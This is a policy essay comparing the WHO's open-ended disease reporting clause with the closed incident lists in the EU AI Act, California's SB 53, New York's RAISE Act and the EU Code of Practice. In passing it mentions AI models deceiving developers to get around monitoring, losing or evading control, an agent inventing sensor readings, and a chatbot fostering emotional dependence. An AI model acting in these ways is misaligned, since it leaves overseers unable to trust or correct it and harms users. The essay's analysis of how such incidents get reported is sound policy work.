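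WHO's member states adopted a new version in 2005, and it took effect in 2007. Anema, Druyts and colleagues (2012), in *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*, call the shift from named diseases to events a major innovation. The current text, in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), treats events in three ways:

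- A country must always report a case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza.
- It must assess any event that involves cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, Ebola or certain other diseases.
- It must also assess any other event of potential international concern, including one with an unknown cause.

The assessment consists of four questions. Is the public health impact serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk of international spread? Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade? If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours.

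Under this open clause, an official who encounters an unfamiliar disease has to answer the same four questions about it as about cholera. This is more than an ordinary catch-all category requires, and people tend to underweight such categories.

In 2024, after the Covid-19 pandemic, member states added an example to the open clause, clusters of severe respiratory disease "of unknown or novel cause". This wording describes a danger by its symptoms, so it can apply before anyone has identified the virus.

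### An outbreak of unexplained pneumonia

In *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues tested how consistently officials use the questions. They asked the 193 national offices that report to WHO to judge ten invented events, and 142 replied. Seven experts judged the same events.

One event was an outbreak of pneumonia that resembled SARS and had killed health workers. Its impact was serious because people had died and WHO's guidance treats cases among health staff as a sign of high impact. It was also unusual under the guidance because the cases were more severe than expected. Those two answers are enough to oblige the country to notify WHO, whatever it decides about international spread, on which fewer than 60% of the offices gave the same answer. An illness like SARS could clearly spread between countries, but the questions in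 the guidance are mostly about circumstances, such as whether a patient has recently been abroad.

Most offices reported the five events that the experts considered reportable, with a median agreement of 82%. On the four events that the experts would not have reported, median agreement was 51%. For example, the offices split almost evenly over a moderate rise in dengue fever and over a local infection that resisted every antibiotic.

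Many officials also departed from the rule, with 64% of the offices giving at least one verdict that didn't follow from their own answers to the four questions. Naming a disease didn't guarantee a report either. Countries must always report wild polio, yet at least 9% of the offices did not say that they would report the polio case. The survey may have confused some of them, because they had to answer the four questions even for polio.

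### Testing the questions on real diseases

Ten invented events are too few to estimate recall. *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) used 175 real events, including new infections and new kinds of drug resistance. An investigator answered the four questions using only what people knew at the time. Three experts then judged, with hindsight, which events had been of international concern.

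The investigator would have reported 44 of the 46 events of concern, a recall of 96%, and 80 of the 129 other events, a false-alarm rate of 62%.

This nearly measures recall on unlisted harms. A new pathogen caused 19 of the 46 important events, and no list of diseases could have named it beforehand. The investigator missed only two events in total, so he must have caught at least 17 of those 19.

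The study probably overstates how well the questions work, though. The investigator could recognise famous outbreaks. The experts also defined "international concern" using hindsight versions of the same four questions, so the study tests whether officials can predict the answers but doesn't test whether the questions are the right ones.

Predictions matched the experts' later view only 50% of the time for seriousness and 58% for unusualness, but 81% for international spread and 96% for travel and trade restrictions. Edelstein and colleagues suggest tightening the first two questions if WHO ever needs fewer false alarms. That could exclude some diseases nobody has seen before, which the words "serious" and "unusual" now let the rule cover.

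### Why reports still arrive late

Countries have been slower to report than these tests would suggest. Haustein and colleagues cite a WHO audit that found the national offices were not yet a major source of early information about outbreaks. They doubt that the four questions are the cause.

Anema and colleagues surveyed 133 of the offices in 2009 and 2010 and found some more likely causes of delay. Although 89% considered the 24-hour deadline reasonable, 40% needed clearance from two or three people or offices before notifying WHO. Some feared that telling WHO too early would bring needless media attention (28%), alarm their own government (25%), or lead to restrictions on trade or travel (18%). The survey recorded what officials said about delays and did not measure them. The deadline also allows delay, because the 24 hours start only once the country has assessed the event.

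An office also can't report events it has no information about. The open clause covers chemical and radioactive leaks as well as infections, but only 39% of the offices had access to data on chemical contamination and 29% to data on radiation, compared with 95% for new types of influenza. Broadening a rule doesn't give the people who apply it more evidence. Similarly, a monitor that reads an agent's commands but not its sensor data will miss hazards that appear only in the sensor data, even if its rules cover them.

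The Regulations partly make up for this with a second channel. WHO may act on reports from other sources and ask the country to verify them, and the country must give a first reply within 24 hours. A doctor can therefore start the process even if the national office has not reported the event.

### What the EU AI Act makes reportable

The rules for AI rely much more on closed lists. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a "serious incident", which is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

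- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The list has no catch-all entry for other harms. But it names outcomes, whatever their cause, so it covers more than a list of misdeeds would. Suppose the Act applied to the lift company's agent. If an engineer skipped an inspection because of the made-up readings and a passenger was badly hurt, the injury would be reportable even though nobody had listed invented data as a danger. If the engineer noticed the made-up readings before anyone was hurt, there would be nothing to report. The disease rules are broader in this respect, because they cover events that *may* become an emergency.

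The third entry refers to other EU laws, so it covers new obligations as legislators add them, without an amendment to the definition. However, the Commission's draft would require a report only if the infringement significantly interferes with people's rights on a large scale. The Commission explains that without a filter, authorities could receive many reports that need no action.

The EU AI Act requires two groups of companies to report serious incidents. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, must tell national authorities within 15 days, or sooner after a death or a disruption of infrastructure. The EU has postponed most duties for these systems to December 2027 or August 2028, so this requirement will probably matter little until then. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, report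 to the EU's AI Office. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, quotes a clause that requires them to do so "without undue delay".

### California and New York

California's law covers fewer events. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines by the computing power used in training. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers four things:

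- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and this results in death or injury
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm
- developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

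Catastrophic risk is itself a closed category, defined as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Because the risk must be "foreseeable", a disaster that nobody could have predicted arguably falls outside the definition.

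Only the entry on deception applies before anyone has been harmed. It is useful because a model that hides its behaviour from a monitor may also be hiding harms not on the monitor's list.

Members of the public can submit reports too, but the state's form must ask for "the reasons the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident". Somebody who has seen an unlisted harm has no good answer. Starting in 2027, the law also provides for a yearly review of how it defines the models and developers it covers, but not of how it defines the incidents they must report.

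New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments align the Act with California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that New York's reporting form also requires developers to state why an incident qualifies. The form will therefore have the same gap as California's.

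### An open search in the EU Code of Practice

The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice that helps providers of general-purpose models show that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, about two months after the legal deadline, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Its safety chapter names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess for its most capable models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

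Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond those four. The AI Act's definition of these risks includes foreseeable harm to public health or to society as a whole, if it can spread at scale. Among these AI rules, this requirement is the closest to the open clause for diseases. But health officials judge whether something that has happened is serious or unusual, while developers have to imagine the harm first. The fault-tree experiments suggest that people who do this will overestimate how much they have covered.

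### Emotional dependence on a chatbot

Which events must be reported depends heavily on the wording of the list. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, and 20,000 of them come to depend on it so heavily that they withdraw from friends and family. Two hundred of these develop depression so severe that they can't work.

Under the EU AI Act, the 200 cases might count as serious harm to health. The Commission's draft definition includes psychological disease that impairs daily functioning. It was written for high-risk systems, and an ordinary chatbot is probably not one, but the AI Office could read the definition the same way for general-purpose models. The other 19,800 people would be unlikely to count, however lonely they had become.

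The provider could still argue that no incident had occurred. The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance and a malfunction as a failure to work as intended, but a chatbot that is always available and affectionate may be working as its designers intended.

Causation would also be hard to establish. The draft covers only harm that probably would not have happened without the incident. Depression is common, so 200 cases among 10 million users would not stand out. Researchers would have to compare rates in large groups, as they did with heart attacks among women on the pill.

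California law would not require the company to report anything. The 200 people harmed are well above the threshold of 50, but the chatbot has not helped with a weapon, committed a crime or evaded anyone's control, and the harm built up over many conversations instead of in a single incident. The same is probably true in New York, whose law closely follows California's.

The Code's entry on harmful manipulation might cover a chatbot that a company designed to keep lonely people attached. The entry is a poorer fit for unintended dependence, so the company would have to identify that risk in its open search. It could, because developers already know about the problem. But a company can know about a risk and still not test for it, as happened with OpenAI's launch checks.

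A rule modelled on the disease questions would probably require a report of mass dependence on a chatbot, because such dependence is unusual and can cross borders as easily as the chatbot does. Those two answers would be enough even if officials disagreed about how serious the dependence was.

| Rule | What it lists | Open clause | Would the company have to act on the dependence? |
|---|---|---|---|
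| Disease regulations, as a model | Four diseases that always count, and others to assess | Yes, any event that meets two of four criteria | Probably |
| EU AI Act | Four kinds of outcome | No | Perhaps, for the 200 severe cases |
| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of incident | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Four systemic risks | Yes, a search for other systemic risks | Only if the search identified it |

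### The ban on nudification apps

Legislators can also add a harm to a list after it appears. The original list of prohibited practices in the EU's AI Act did not include apps that turn an ordinary photo of someone into a realistic nude. An amendment added them, with effect from 2 December 2026.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes how this happened. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments meant mainly to simplify the Act, which did not include the ban. The Council, which represents the member states, added one in March 2026, and the European Parliament proposed a similar text at the same time. The final law, published in July, made the ban binding. The whole process took about nine months, which is fast for EU legislation. The ban might have taken much longer if legislators had not already been amending the Act for other reasons.

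The original gap existed even though the harm was already known. An app called DeepNude was producing fake nudes in 2019, five years before the EU adopted the AI Act. The Act did deal with deepfakes, but it treated them mainly as a kind of deception, requiring people to disclose that the images were artificial. A label does little to reduce the humiliation of someone whose classmates are passing round a fake nude of her.

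The new entry bans apps sold for this purpose. It also bans a general image generator if its design makes such pictures reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and its provider has not taken reasonable safety measures. A company therefore can't avoid the ban just by advertising its product as a photo editor.

But the ban still covers only AI-generated child sexual abuse material and realistic material that shows an identifiable adult's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity without consent. It would not cover a fake video of a real person being beaten, which could be just as cruel.

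Someone who breaks a ban has done something wrong, but a company that reports an incident may not have. This is a reason to accept narrower wording in a ban than in a list of reportable events.

### The case for lists in law

Companies need to know in advance what the law requires, particularly when they can be punished for not complying. In California, a large developer can be penalized up to $1 million for failing to report an incident. Hochul said the first version of New York's Act would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

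The disease studies support her concern. On four of the ten invented events, the national offices split between 54–46 and 60–40 over whether to report, even though many respondents were doctors or epidemiologists. A court could hardly fine a company for wrongly answering a question that divides professionals so evenly.

Lists don't remove such disputes, though. Under the EU's definition, somebody still has to decide when harm is "serious", and the Commission's draft takes several pages to explain the term. Damage to property, for example, should exceed 5% of the purchase price to count as serious. California's entry on deception depends on whether a model's behaviour shows a "materially increased" risk, which may be no easier to judge than whether a disease is unusual.

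A closed list also limits defensive reporting. If a company risks a fine for staying silent but faces no penalty for a needless report, it will report anything doubtful. Suppose AI companies come across 1,000 unusual events a year, of which 20 matter, and judge them the way Edelstein and colleagues' investigator judged diseases. The authorities would receive about 19 important reports and 608 unimportant ones. A well-staffed office could read them all, but a chatbot company with millions of users could easily have far more than 1,000 unusual events. Edelstein and colleagues considered the disease rule's high false-alarm rate acceptable only because countries were sending WHO so few reports.

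These arguments are stronger against punishing companies for failing to report something vague than against having an open channel at all. WHO cannot fine a country that misjudges an outbreak, which may be one reason governments could accept such a broad duty. Under the Regulations, a country that doesn't have enough information to answer the four questions should still keep WHO informed and consult it.

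AI laws could combine the two approaches by fining companies that fail to report a listed incident and requiring them, without the threat of fines, to consult the regulator about anything else serious and unusual. Companies might ignore a duty that carries no penalty, especially if they fear bad publicity. Keeping reports confidential could ease that fear, and California already exempts incident reports from its public records law. The state also has a reporting form that anyone can fill in. Legislators could open it to unlisted harms simply by letting people skip the question about why the incident qualifies.
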